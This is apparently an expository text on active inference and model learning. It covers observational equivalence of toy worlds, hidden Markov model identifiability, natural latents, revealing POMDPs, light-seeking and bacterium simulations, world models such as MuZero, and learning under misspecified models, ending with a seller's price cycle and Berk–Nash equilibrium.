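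An agent that always waits cannot tell A from B. In both worlds, any sequence of n observations has probability 1/2ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence, and here that ratio is always 1. If the agent starts out thinking B is twice as likely as A, it will still think so after a million observations.

The agent can tell the two worlds apart by pressing "hold". In B the next observation always repeats the last one, while in A it does so half the time. Each repeat doubles the odds in favour of B, so ten repeats raise them 1,024-fold. A single change of side rules out B. If the agent is in A, the first change takes two presses on average.

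An agent could work out beforehand that "hold" is worth pressing. Suppose its model has a hidden state for which of the two worlds it is in, with probability one half each. It then expects a repeat after "hold" with probability 0.75, and it expects pressing "hold" to give it 0.311 bits of information about which world it is in. Waiting would give it no information, so the information-seeking part of expected free energy favours "hold".

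An agent whose model contains only world A has no such incentive, and it could not detect its mistake from its surprise. Its model gives every observation probability one half, so its surprise is 0.693 nats per observation in both worlds, even if it presses "hold" a hundred times in B and sees heads every time. A model of world B would reduce its surprise at those observations to zero, but the agent can discover this only by trying such a model.

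Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, studied this problem for worlds whose state is a function of past observations and actions, as it is in A and B. They proved that if two models agree on every history that an agent's way of acting can produce, the agent's odds between them never change, and they checked the proof in Lean. In their example, an agent in a corridor can "wait" or "run". In one model, the first observation is stored and shown again at the far end, while in the other a coin toss decides what is shown there. An agent that always waits can pass through every state of the first model and still learn nothing about which model is right, because it never takes the action that would reveal the difference.

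Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that runs two candidate models side by side. It searches the pairs of states that the agent can reach for one where an available action would have different results under the two models. For A and B, with "hold" available, the search would return the instruction to look once and then press "hold". On 3,700 pairs of models, the algorithm's results matched a check of every possible history up to a fixed length. Someone must write down both candidates before it can run. Murjani and Patel also describe a freight planner who avoids a lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from the resulting records whether lateness there persists into the next period, but could test this by sending a shipment straight after a late one.

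### Differences that no experiment reveals

No such test exists for B and C. Write o for a sequence of observations, a for the actions and z for the history of the lamp. The probability of o in world C is a sum over everything the lamp might have done:

p_C(o | a) = Σ_z p_B(o | a) p(z | o, a) = p_B(o | a)

The second step holds because the probabilities of the lamp's histories add up to 1. The argument works even if the coin or the agent's actions influence the lamp, as long as the lamp influences nothing that the agent sees. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) notes more generally that one can construct a hidden Markov model with more states that generates the same observations.

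A preference for simple models would lead the agent to choose B, but that preference would have to come from its prior. Bayesian comparison often penalises extra adjustable parameters because they spread a model's probability over more possible observations. The lamp's parameters incur no such penalty, because B and C give the same probability to every observation. This equivalence also depends on the interface, since an agent with a window into the sealed room could tell the two worlds apart.

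A hidden variable can be undetectable even if, unlike the lamp, it affects every observation. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. At each step the world draws a coin at random, tosses it, shows the result and puts the coin back. The probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, regardless of earlier results. The bag is therefore observationally equivalent to a single fair coin, and to a bag with one 90% coin and one 10% coin.

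### How much of a hidden Markov model the observations settle

*On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (Blackwell and Koopmans, 1957) studies a chain with four hidden states that outputs 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. Twelve free numbers specify the chain's transition probabilities. The paper shows that, outside some exceptional cases, the probabilities of eight short sequences, none longer than four symbols, determine the probability of every sequence. Two such chains that agree on those eight probabilities therefore produce every sequence with the same probability, even if their transition probabilities differ.

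Gilbert's later paper, also called *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, counts the undetermined parameters in general. If a chain has N states, and n(ε) of them show the symbol ε, the observations leave Σ n(ε)² − N parameters undetermined and determine at most N² − Σ n(ε)². Blackwell and Koopmans's chain has twelve parameters, of which 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 are undetermined and at most 16 − 8 = 8 are determined. The undetermined parameters can vary only within limits, because no transition probability can be negative.

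Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, used linear algebra to completely solve the problem of when two different chains generate the same observed process. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, credits them with an algorithm that decides this for any two hidden Markov models.

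Jaeger's approach avoids the ambiguity by leaving out hidden causes. It describes a process by how each new observation changes the predictions of everything that may follow. Observations determine these predictions, so Jaeger can estimate such models directly from data. However, the matrices may contain negative numbers, so one can no longer read their entries as the probabilities of hidden states.

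Letting the agent act narrows the ambiguity, as "hold" does for A and B, but does not always remove it. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two different POMDPs, each with only three states, that give the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions.

### In what sense a model can match its world

These results bear on the dispute over how closely a good model should resemble its process. Da Costa and colleagues write that agents continually update their model to "mirror the environment and its dynamics". Several papers go further and argue that, under certain assumptions, minimising free energy synchronises an agent's internal states with external states. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* tries to make precise what it could mean for a model to match its process. It treats them as POMDPs with the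 same actions and observations, and compares them using coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by their outputs over time. It considers three definitions of equivalence.

*State-by-state equivalence* matches the states of one POMDP with states of the other. Two states match if they give every observation the same probability and if, for each action, they lead with the same probability to each group of matching states. The definition correctly treats worlds B and C as equivalent, because C's two states for each side of the coin, one with the lamp on and one with it off, both match B's single state for that side. But it treats the bag and the fair coin as different, because one state of the bag produces heads 80% of the time and no state of the fair coin does. The paper rejects the definition as too strict, since an agent can do well with a model that doesn't reproduce the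 world's own states.

*Belief equivalence* compares the belief states that an agent could hold about each POMDP. Two beliefs match if, for each action, they lead with the same probability to each group of matching beliefs. Observations don't appear in this condition, because the definition averages over them. If one group contains all beliefs about both POMDPs, each belief leads to that group with probability 1, so the condition holds. Any two POMDPs with the same actions therefore count as equivalent.

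The paper prefers *distribution equivalence*, which compares probability distributions over states. A distribution gives each observation a probability, averaged over the states, and each action turns the distribution into a new one. Two distributions match if they give the observations the same probabilities now and after any sequence of actions. Individual states need not correspond, so the bag now matches the fair coin, because an even distribution over the two coins gives heads a probability of 0.5 at every step. The definition suits an agent that tries to predict its observations and has no access to external states, and it allows a simple model to match a complicated world.

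However, this definition counts the toy worlds A and B as equivalent, although an agent can tell them apart by pressing "hold". Before the first observation, the coin in B is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both tossing and holding it keep the distribution even. Heads therefore has probability 0.5 after any sequence of actions, just as in A. The definition compares the probability of one observation at a time, but A and B differ in the joint probabilities of successive observations.

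One can repair the definition by requiring the match to persist after each observation, when both distributions have been updated by Bayes' rule. Once the agent has seen heads, the distribution for B puts all its probability on heads, so "hold" gives heads with probability 1 in B but 0.5 in A. With this added requirement, distribution equivalence is the same as observational equivalence.

| Pair of worlds | Can an experiment separate them? | State-by-state | Belief | Distribution, before any observation |
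|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes, with "hold" | different | same | same |
| B and C | no | same | same | same |
| One fair coin and the bag | no | different | same | same |

The paper describes the end point at which model and process match, but not the learning that might take an agent there or how the agent chooses its actions. It covers only discrete probabilities, while large parts of active inference use continuous ones. Its definitions are exact, so a model whose predictions are wrong by a tenth of a percent is not equivalent. The paper points to approximate versions in machine learning as a way forward.

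### Two agents with the same predictions

Two agents can make identical predictions using different hidden variables, because observations do not determine those variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a hidden variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in the other's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, each of which may be a large batch of data. Each agent also has a hidden variable that accounts for any connection between X₁ and X₂, so the two are independent given that variable.

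Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own. They call such a variable a *natural latent* ("latent" means hidden).

One direction of the proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's variable, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The value of Alice's variable calculated from X₁ is then independent of the value calculated from X₂. But the two values always agree, and independent quantities can do that only if neither varies. So Bob's variable determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden variable, because fixing either one makes the pair independent. So if Alice's variable is a function of each variable Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂.

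Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. In the earlier example of the prize in the box, the prize's position is not a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are single readings, because one reading from the 70% sensor leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of a hundred readings each, either batch nearly determines the position, so the position is very nearly a natural latent.

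The theorem allows for such small errors. In a worked example, someone who starts out knowing nothing about a coin's bias tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Anyone who knows the coin's bias is therefore uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

Two models that predict the same observations can differ in what they contain. If Alice's model includes the lamp, no observation reveals whether it is on, and Bob's model may have nothing that corresponds to it. If Alice believes that a coin is drawn from the bag at each step, while Bob believes in one fair coin, the drawn coin has no counterpart in Bob's model.

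The argument works even if Bob is not an agent. For a fixed sequence of actions, the external state of a POMDP at a given moment makes the observations up to that moment independent of the later ones. If Alice predicts correctly and has a hidden variable that can be determined from either the earlier or the later observations alone, then by the same proof that variable is a function of the external state. In world B, the side of the coin meets this condition as long as the agent keeps pressing "hold". Natural latents are thus one kind of hidden variable guaranteed to correspond to something in the process. The guarantee often doesn't apply, because many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. For Alice and Bob, it also requires that they divide their observations in the same way.

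### What it costs to tell worlds apart

Worlds that are not equivalent may still take an impractical number of trials to distinguish. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a POMDP that works like a combination lock. Suppose it has 30 steps and two buttons. The lock starts in a good state, and pressing the wrong button at any step puts it in a bad state for the rest of the trial. Both states look the same until the last step, when the lock opens if it is still in the good state.

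There are 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) possible codes. Two locks with different codes are not observationally equivalent, since a code that opens one fails on the other. But each failed trial rules out only one code, so the agent needs about half a billion trials on average, which would take 17 years at one per second. The first trial gives about 0.00000003 of the 30 bits the agent needs to know the code. Better reasoning cannot help, because the observations before the last step contain no information about the code. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016), which introduced this kind of lock, proved that the number of trials must grow as Kᴴ, where K is the number of actions and H the number of steps.

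Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct press. The agent can infer from a missing click that the other button was right, so it needs at most 30 failed trials to learn the code. Even an unreliable click helps. Suppose the lock clicks 55% of the time in the good state and 45% of the time in the bad state. The agent can work out the code one step at a time by repeating each step about 1,400 times and checking whether the lock clicks more than half the time. The chance of error is less than one in a thousand for each button, and the whole code takes about 42,000 trials.

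Liu and colleagues turned this contrast into a general condition. They arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each state and take its smallest singular value, α. This value sets a lower bound on how much the distribution of observations changes when the distribution over states changes. It is 0 for the silent lock, 0.1 for the lock with the unreliable click and 1 for the lock with the perfect click. They call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if α is above zero at every step. They proved that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in such POMDPs in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with 1/α and the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps.

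Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It picks the model with the highest predicted reward and follows the policy that is best under that model. If the agent does not get that reward, the model fits the new data poorly, and the algorithm moves on to another. This reduces the number of trials needed but not the amount of computation. A straightforward implementation takes exponential time in the worst case, and even planning with a fully known POMDP is very hard in general.

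A single observation cannot meet the condition when there are more states than observations, as in the W-maze with its 64 poses and 20 views. Liu and colleagues therefore also allow the next m observations together to reveal the state. The number of trials needed then includes a factor that grows exponentially with m, and they proved that this is unavoidable, since with A actions some problems need on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ trials. The number of trials also depends on the strength of the signal, α. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that it must grow as 1/α² in the hardest cases, so halving α can quadruple the number of trials. The best known algorithms have the same 1/α² growth.

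The condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast learning. World C never satisfies it, because no number of observations reveals the lamp. Yet an agent can learn to act in C as fast as in B by ignoring the lamp.

Learning to act well is also easier than learning the right model. The bag with the 80% and 20% coins is weakly revealing, with α = 0.6, but no amount of data distinguishes it from the bag with the 90% and 10% coins. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model that predicts well must also have nearly correct transition and observation probabilities, apart from the names of its states. The observations must be revealing, the agent must try every action regularly, the process must keep returning to every state, and different distributions over states must lead to different distributions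 at the next step.

The bag fails this last requirement because each coin is drawn at random, regardless of which coin came before. If the world instead kept the same coin 90% of the time, that coin's bias would show up in the runs of heads and tails. From a long enough record, the agent could then work out how often the coin changes and how biased each coin is.

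## A light-seeking robot and a simulated bacterium with inaccurate models

The toy worlds in the last section showed that even a perfect record of observations leaves much undetermined. Some agents do well with far less, using models that omit most of the world or describe it wrongly. Researchers call a model *action-oriented* if its job is to support the agent's behaviour, whether or not it describes the world fully or correctly. Two simulations show how such models work, and the second also shows how one can trap the agent that uses it.

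### A vehicle that drives to the light

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, simulated a small wheeled vehicle that moves towards light. The generative process contains a light source and a round body with a position and a heading. The body has a noisy light sensor on each side and a motor for each wheel. The agent's Markov blanket consists only of four observations (the two brightness readings and the speeds of the two wheels) and two actions (the motor speeds).

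A designer might have given this agent a map showing itself and the lamp. Baltieri and Buckley gave it four hidden states, one behind each reading: the brightness on the left and right (l_L and l_R) and the speeds of the left and right wheels (m_L and m_R). With x for a brightness reading and y for a speed reading, the whole model is

x_L = l_L + noise, x_R = l_R + noise

y_L = m_L + noise, y_R = m_R + noise

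m_R = l_L + noise, m_L = l_R + noise

The model doesn't represent a lamp, distance or a body. Its last line links each wheel to the sensor on the opposite side, so that the right wheel's speed matches the brightness on the left. This misdescribes the true process, in which light affects a wheel only through the agent's own commands.

Each noise term has a *precision*, the inverse of its variance, which sets how much an error counts. For one sensor and the wheel linked to it, the free energy, apart from a constant, is

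F = ½ [pₓ(x − l)² + p_y(y − m)² + p_m(m − l)²].

Suppose the left sensor reads 10, the right wheel is still, and the precisions are 100 for brightness, 10 for the link and 1 for wheel speed. The beliefs that minimise F are a brightness of 9.91 and a wheel speed of 9.01. F is then 45, almost all of it because the agent believes that a stationary wheel is turning. The agent can't lower F further by changing its beliefs, so it raises the motor speed until the wheel reads 10, and F falls to zero.

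When the lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right sensor 4. The right wheel then turns faster than the left, and the vehicle swings left until the readings are equal. As the vehicle gets closer, both readings rise and it speeds up. The ten simulated vehicles started from random positions and headings. Baltieri and Buckley varied the precisions by up to 20% to check that the behaviour did not depend on their exact values.

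Free energy reached its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, while the plotted vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp. The model sets no target brightness, so free energy is as low far from the lamp as beside it. The agent reaches the light as a side effect of matching its wheels' motion to its sensor readings.

The agent's behavior depends on its precisions as well as its equations. When Baltieri and Buckley raised the precision of the wheel readings and lowered that of the link, the vehicle did not move. Their explanation is that the belief about each wheel then follows what the wheel is already doing, so the motors have no error to correct. They compare this to akinesia, the inability to start a movement in some motor disorders.

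Rewriting only the link produced three other behaviours from the same body in the same world. If each wheel turns faster as its own side gets brighter, the vehicle flees the light and slows down at a distance. If each wheel turns more slowly as its own side gets brighter, the vehicle approaches and slows down near the lamp. If each wheel turns more slowly as the opposite side gets brighter, the vehicle turns away and speeds up as it leaves.

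Baltieri and Buckley concede that one could argue this agent lacks a generative model in the strict sense, because its model treats every brightness as equally likely before each reading and so cannot predict its sensory data. The four vehicles come from a book by Valentino Braitenberg, whose versions simply wire sensors to motors. Whether an observer may ascribe a model to such a simple machine is a separate question. Preliminary results suggested that the free energy version performs better under heavy noise, because its equations smooth the readings.

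### A bacterium that learns its own model

Baltieri and Buckley wrote their model by hand. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, asked what kind of model an agent would learn for itself while pursuing a goal. Their agent imitates how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food, though they do not intend it to be biologically realistic.

The process is a plane with a chemical source, in which the bacterium has a position and a heading. The bacterium observes only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can *run*, which moves it one unit forward, or *tumble*, which turns it to a random new heading. Its model has two hidden states, "rising" and "falling", and the observation always reveals which one holds. Four unknown probabilities describe how each action changes the state, and the bacterium starts with random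 values for them.

| Present state | Action | True chance of "rising" next |
|---|---|---|
| rising | run | nearly 1 |
| rising | tumble | about 0.5 |
| falling | run | nearly 0 |
| falling | tumble | about 0.5 |

To climb towards the source, the bacterium should run when the concentration is rising and tumble when it is falling. Its model therefore only has to rank running above tumbling in "rising" and tumbling above running in "falling". A model with the values 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 is wrong in every row but still produces the right behaviour.

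Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions while learning. The reward-seeking agent chose actions that it expected to lead to "rising", the observation it preferred. The information-seeking agent chose actions that it expected to teach it most about the four probabilities. The combined agent added the two scores, as active inference prescribes, and the random agent used neither. The researchers weighted the reward score by one tenth in the combined agent's sum to keep the two scores in a similar range, so the theory alone did not determine the balance between them.

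The researchers then froze each learned model, put the bacterium 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps. All agents used the combined strategy here, so any difference came from the models. They measured a model's accuracy by its divergence from a model with the same two states trained on unlimited, unbiased data. For each strategy and length of training, they averaged over 300 models.

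| Strategy while learning | Accuracy of the model | Behaviour in the test | No progress after 4,000 learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | lowest | little better than untrained | 36% |
| Information-seeking | highest | reached the source's vicinity, after longer learning | 0% |
| Combined | in between | ended closest, after the least learning | 0% |
| Random | highest | reached the source's vicinity, after longer learning | 0% |

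The best behaviour therefore came from a moderately accurate model. The combined agent spent most of its time running up the gradient, so it learned more than any other agent about running in "rising" and less about the other three cases. When the researchers reversed its preference, it ran down the gradient and learned most about running in "falling". The random agent's models were as accurate as the information-seeking agent's only because this world is so small. In a larger world, the information-seeking agent's models were considerably more accurate.

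A model's accuracy also depends on which actions it is tested on. Tschantz and colleagues had each agent predict the results of its own choices and of random actions. The reward-seeking agent had the least accurate model overall but made the smallest errors in predicting the results of its own choices. The information-seeking agent made the largest errors on its own choices because it kept choosing actions whose results it could not yet predict.

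### How behaviour can protect a bad model

About a third of the reward-seeking agents never learned to climb the gradient. An agent counted as a failure if it moved no more than 50 units towards the source in the test. Extending the learning from 4,000 to 10,000 steps made no difference. The researchers examined one failed model and found that the agent tumbled constantly, even when the concentration was rising.

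Suppose an agent in "rising" starts out believing that running will keep it there with probability 0.3 and tumbling with probability 0.7. It tumbles, and experience brings its estimate for tumbling down to the true value of 0.5. That is still higher than 0.3, so it keeps tumbling. The true probability for running is nearly 1, but the agent never runs and so never corrects its estimate. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate is likely to get stuck this way if its estimate for running starts below both 0.5 and its estimate for tumbling. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap".

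The agent's predictions about what it does are correct, so its surprise does not reveal the error in its model. Similarly, an agent that always waits cannot tell a tossed coin from a held one. The truth is among the values the model could take, and a few runs would be enough to start correcting the model. The problem is harder when an agent's hypotheses exclude the truth.

Seeking information leads the agent to make those runs. A combined agent that started with one of the bad models tumbled for about 900 steps. As it learned about tumbling, it expected less information from another tumble, until running had the higher total score. The agent then ran, found that the concentration kept rising, and from then on ran for the reward as well. It stopped learning about tumbling before it had removed all its uncertainty, because by then it could achieve its goal.

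Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux (2026), in *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks*, later applied this kind of model to real cells of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims towards light. Their model has five hidden states for the angle between the cell's heading and the light. Light from straight ahead and light from straight behind give similar weak readings, so tumbling helps the cell tell them apart. With the cells' reward inferred from 30 recorded swimming paths, the model reproduced how closely the cells align with the light. A purely mechanical simulation, in which the tumbling rate depends on the true angle, did about as well. The recordings are therefore compatible with information-seeking cells but give no particular reason to prefer that account.

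### Must a model resemble the world?

These agents bear on a long dispute in active inference over whether a generative model recapitulates the statistical or causal structure of the generative process. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* cites the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Paweł Gładziejewski, along with Friston and others, for the view that it does. One reason to expect this is that if a model is wrong in some important way, observations will stay more surprising than they need to be, however the agent revises its beliefs. Pressure to lower free energy should then push the model towards the structure of the world. An accurate model is also useful because the agent can apply the same knowledge to any goal.

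The philosopher Andy Clark, and Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, defend the other view, on which a model need capture only what matters for the agent's own actions. A small model costs less energy to maintain and is quicker to use. Baltieri and Buckley add an argument from free energy itself, which one can rearrange as

F = D[b(s) ‖ q(s)] − Σₛ b(s) ln q(o | s).

The first part, *complexity*, measures how far the observations have moved the belief from the prior. The second part, *accuracy*, measures how well the hidden states account for the observations. If two models are equally accurate, the one that requires less revision of beliefs has the lower free energy. This is a good reason to leave out detail, but only detail that doesn't improve predictions.

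The light-seeking vehicle is stronger evidence against the first view. Its model contains no lamp, yet its free energy reaches the minimum almost at once, because the model predicts nothing about brightness and the vehicle acts to make its one substantial prediction come true. Low free energy therefore doesn't show that an agent's model captures the structure of its world. The vehicle also falls outside the formal equivalence in the last section, which requires the model and the process to agree on observations.

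Tschantz and colleagues go further and claim that their agents did well *because* their models departed from the truth. One reason they give is that, in active inference, a bacterium that prefers rising concentrations must "expect" them more often than the world alone would justify. But this inaccuracy results only from encoding goals as predictions, which an agent with separate rewards would not need to do. The combined agent gained from using its limited experience to learn the ones that mattered among the four probabilities. This left errors in the others, but they did not reduce its performance in this test.

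The researchers also chose the two hidden states themselves, so the bacterium did not have to discover which features of its world were worth modelling. They never changed an agent's goal after it had learned, and they acknowledge that a fuller model might transfer better to a new task that needed different behaviour.

### When the goal or the surroundings change

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) provides that test in a larger system, MuZero, a program that plans with a model it learns. The model is action-oriented because it predicts only the reward, the value of the situation (the reward still to come) and the program's next choice, not the next screen or board position.

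In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games. The models predicted rewards well a few steps ahead when the agents acted as usual, but the less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the outcome. In two of the games, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents later found, so an agent could not have discovered those policies by planning alone. The researchers then removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search and keeps it where the model is reliable. Planning still worked to some extent in a pole-balancing game but failed completely in the other two.

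*The LoCA Regret* (2020) tests how well agents adapt when the reward changes in one part of a familiar environment. MuZero adapted much better than a method with no model, but fell well short of ideal even on a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. In experiments with small table-based models, fitting the model partly to the agent's own behaviour could speed up learning on one task but slow adaptation to a change, which may explain MuZero's shortfall. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found similar failures in other modern systems. At least some of the trouble comes from the data the agent keeps. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent called DreamerV2 adapted successfully once its memory discarded old experiences close to new ones.

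In machine learning, a *world model* is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how the model's quality depends on who collects the data. On 31 tasks, it compared an agent that gathered its own experience with one that learned from a complete recording of the first agent's experience. The second agent often did worse, and it did even worse when it learned from only the later, expert part of the recording. In a maze, only the agent that gathered its own data reached the goal.

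Both agents learned by practising inside their models, where they could come to exploit errors that overestimated reward. An agent that acts in the world can correct such an error when it tries to collect the predicted reward and fails, but an agent with only a recording has no way to do this. Reward-seeking therefore corrects errors that make an action look too good but preserves errors that make an action look too bad, such as the bacterium's low estimate for running.

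Chen and colleagues also found a parallel to the bacterium's best strategy. Data from pure exploration led to poor performance on hard tasks, because much of it was irrelevant to the goal. For a four-legged robot learning to run using camera images, data gathered for a mixture of reward and exploration gave better results than data gathered for reward alone. An agent with a recording could also catch up by collecting its own experience whenever its model's errors rose. This added experience averaged about 6% of the size of the recording.

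In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on expert recordings of four tasks and tested them on eight new ones, which had different goals but the same laws of the environment. Every position and action in the new tasks fell within the range seen in training, and only their combinations were unfamiliar. In one training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target. Models that learned this task from images did badly on Avoid-T, in which the agent only has to move around the block without touching it.

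Nam and colleagues also gave some models the true positions of all objects instead of images, to find out where the errors came from. Planning did not get worse on tasks that needed only free movement. It did get worse on every task with new kinds of contact between objects, and prediction errors on those tasks were often ten to a thousand times larger than in training. Some of the failures came from using images, but the models had also learned too little about how objects push one another.

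Expert data can hide the effect of an action altogether. If π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the recordings show the transitions

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

If the expert always takes the same action in some state, the sum has one term, and a model that ignores the action fits the data perfectly. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, varied the action and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behaviour was most uniform. Low sensitivity to the action is not always an error, but one would expect it from a model that had learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of the expert's actions.

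Agents built on language models show a similar limit. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), agents that learned a world model on a small grid game also benefited from it on a larger grid, but not in games with different dynamics.

A model can avoid these failures without copying the whole world. Nam and colleagues describe a condition under which a model can predict correctly for new combinations. The condition is that the next value of each variable depends on only a few others. For example, a block's motion depends on where and how something pushes it, not on where the experimenter wants it to go. A model that has learned this dependence correctly, from a full range of pushes, can predict the block's motion for any target. The model's parts need to resemble the separate mechanisms of the world. None of the equations in the light-seeking vehicle's model describes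 how turning a wheel changes the brightness at a sensor, so Baltieri and Buckley had to write a new link to make the vehicle flee the light.

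## A seller whose model leaves out the truth

A model is *misspecified* if its hypotheses do not include the true process. The model of the bacterium that kept tumbling did include it. An agent with a misspecified model acts on its beliefs, and its actions may in turn affect what it comes to believe.

### Learning when every hypothesis is false

In the simplest case the agent only watches. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and the agent considers four hypotheses: the coin lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, use this example to show that the agent becomes certain of 60%, the hypothesis closest to the truth. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds of 60% against 30% have grown by a factor of (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ / (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 790.

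"Closest" refers to relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the true process and q_θ for hypothesis θ, it is

D[p ‖ q_θ] = Σₒ p(o) ln [p(o) / q_θ(o)].

A hypothesis's relative entropy is its average surprise minus the lowest possible average. It is 0.020 nats per toss for the 60% hypothesis, 0.087 for 30%, and more for the other two. Over t tosses, the odds between two hypotheses change by a factor of roughly e^(t × gap), where the gap is the difference between their relative entropies, so even a small gap eventually makes one far more probable than the other. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved in general that beliefs end up on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended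 this result to models with infinitely many parameters. If the truth is among the hypotheses, its relative entropy is zero and beliefs settle on it.

Beliefs need not settle when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 25% and 75% and starts with even odds. Each head triples the odds of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. A surplus of ten heads in 100 tosses is not unusual, and it raises the odds to 59,049 to 1. Later the tails take the lead and the agent becomes nearly certain of 25%, and it keeps switching between the two forever.

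The prior can break a tie among infinitely many hypotheses when more of it lies near some of them than others. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker whose career has stalled. Two explanations fit the worker's record perfectly. The worker may have no ability, in which case circumstances could be anything, or may have some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. The first explanation requires one coincidence and the second requires two. More of the prior therefore lies close to the first, on hypotheses that fit almost as well, and Jin proves that the worker comes to believe it. In this example, the odds in favor of the first explanation grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations, even though both explanations give every observation the same probability.

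### A price of 2 or a price of 10

When an agent's actions determine which data it sees, they also determine which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studies a seller whose behaviour never settles because of this. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work through a version with two prices.

A firm with no competitors and no costs charges either 2 or 10 in each period and observes how much it sells. Its Markov blanket consists of its prices and its sales. In the generative process,

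sales = 42 − 4 × price + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At a price of 2 the firm sells 34 units on average and earns 68. At a price of 10 it sells 2 and earns 20, so the low price is always better.

The seller's model has the correct form, sales = u − v × price + noise, and the correct noise. But the seller considers only intercepts u from 33 to 40 and slopes v from 3 to 3.5, which excludes the true values of 42 and 4.

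Suppose the seller always charges 2. It learns that average sales are 34, so u − 2v = 34. The only hypothesis within its limits that fits is u = 40, v = 3. That hypothesis predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price.

Now suppose the seller always charges 10. It learns that u − 10v = 2. Every hypothesis (u, v) on the line from (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5) fits this result, and each predicts revenue of at least 53.6 at the low price. The seller is earning 20, so it lowers its price.

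With both prices in its record, the seller cannot fit everything, and the closest hypothesis depends on how often it has charged each price.

| Share of periods at price 10 | Closest hypothesis (u, v) | Predicted revenue at price 2 | Predicted revenue at price 10 | Better price under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (40, 3) | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/36 | (40, 3.33) | 66.7 | 66.7 | equal |
| 1/2 | (39, 3.5) | 64 | 40 | 2 |
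| 1 | (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5) | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| True process | (42, 4) | 68 | 20 | 2 |

The cycle is easier to see if we leave out the noise and assume the seller always follows the closest hypothesis. After 100 periods at a price of 2, the seller switches to 10 and needs only three periods there to change its mind. After 100 periods at 10, it switches to 2 and stays for 3,500 periods before the high price looks attractive again. The switching never stops, because the model's predictions for a price of 10 always become optimistic again while the seller charges 2.

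### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo's solution concept describes where such a process can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of periods in which the agent takes action a. The shares σ are a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief that meets two conditions. Every action with a positive share must be optimal under the belief, and the belief may give weight only to hypotheses that minimise

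Σₐ σ(a) D[p(o | a) ‖ q_θ(o | a)].

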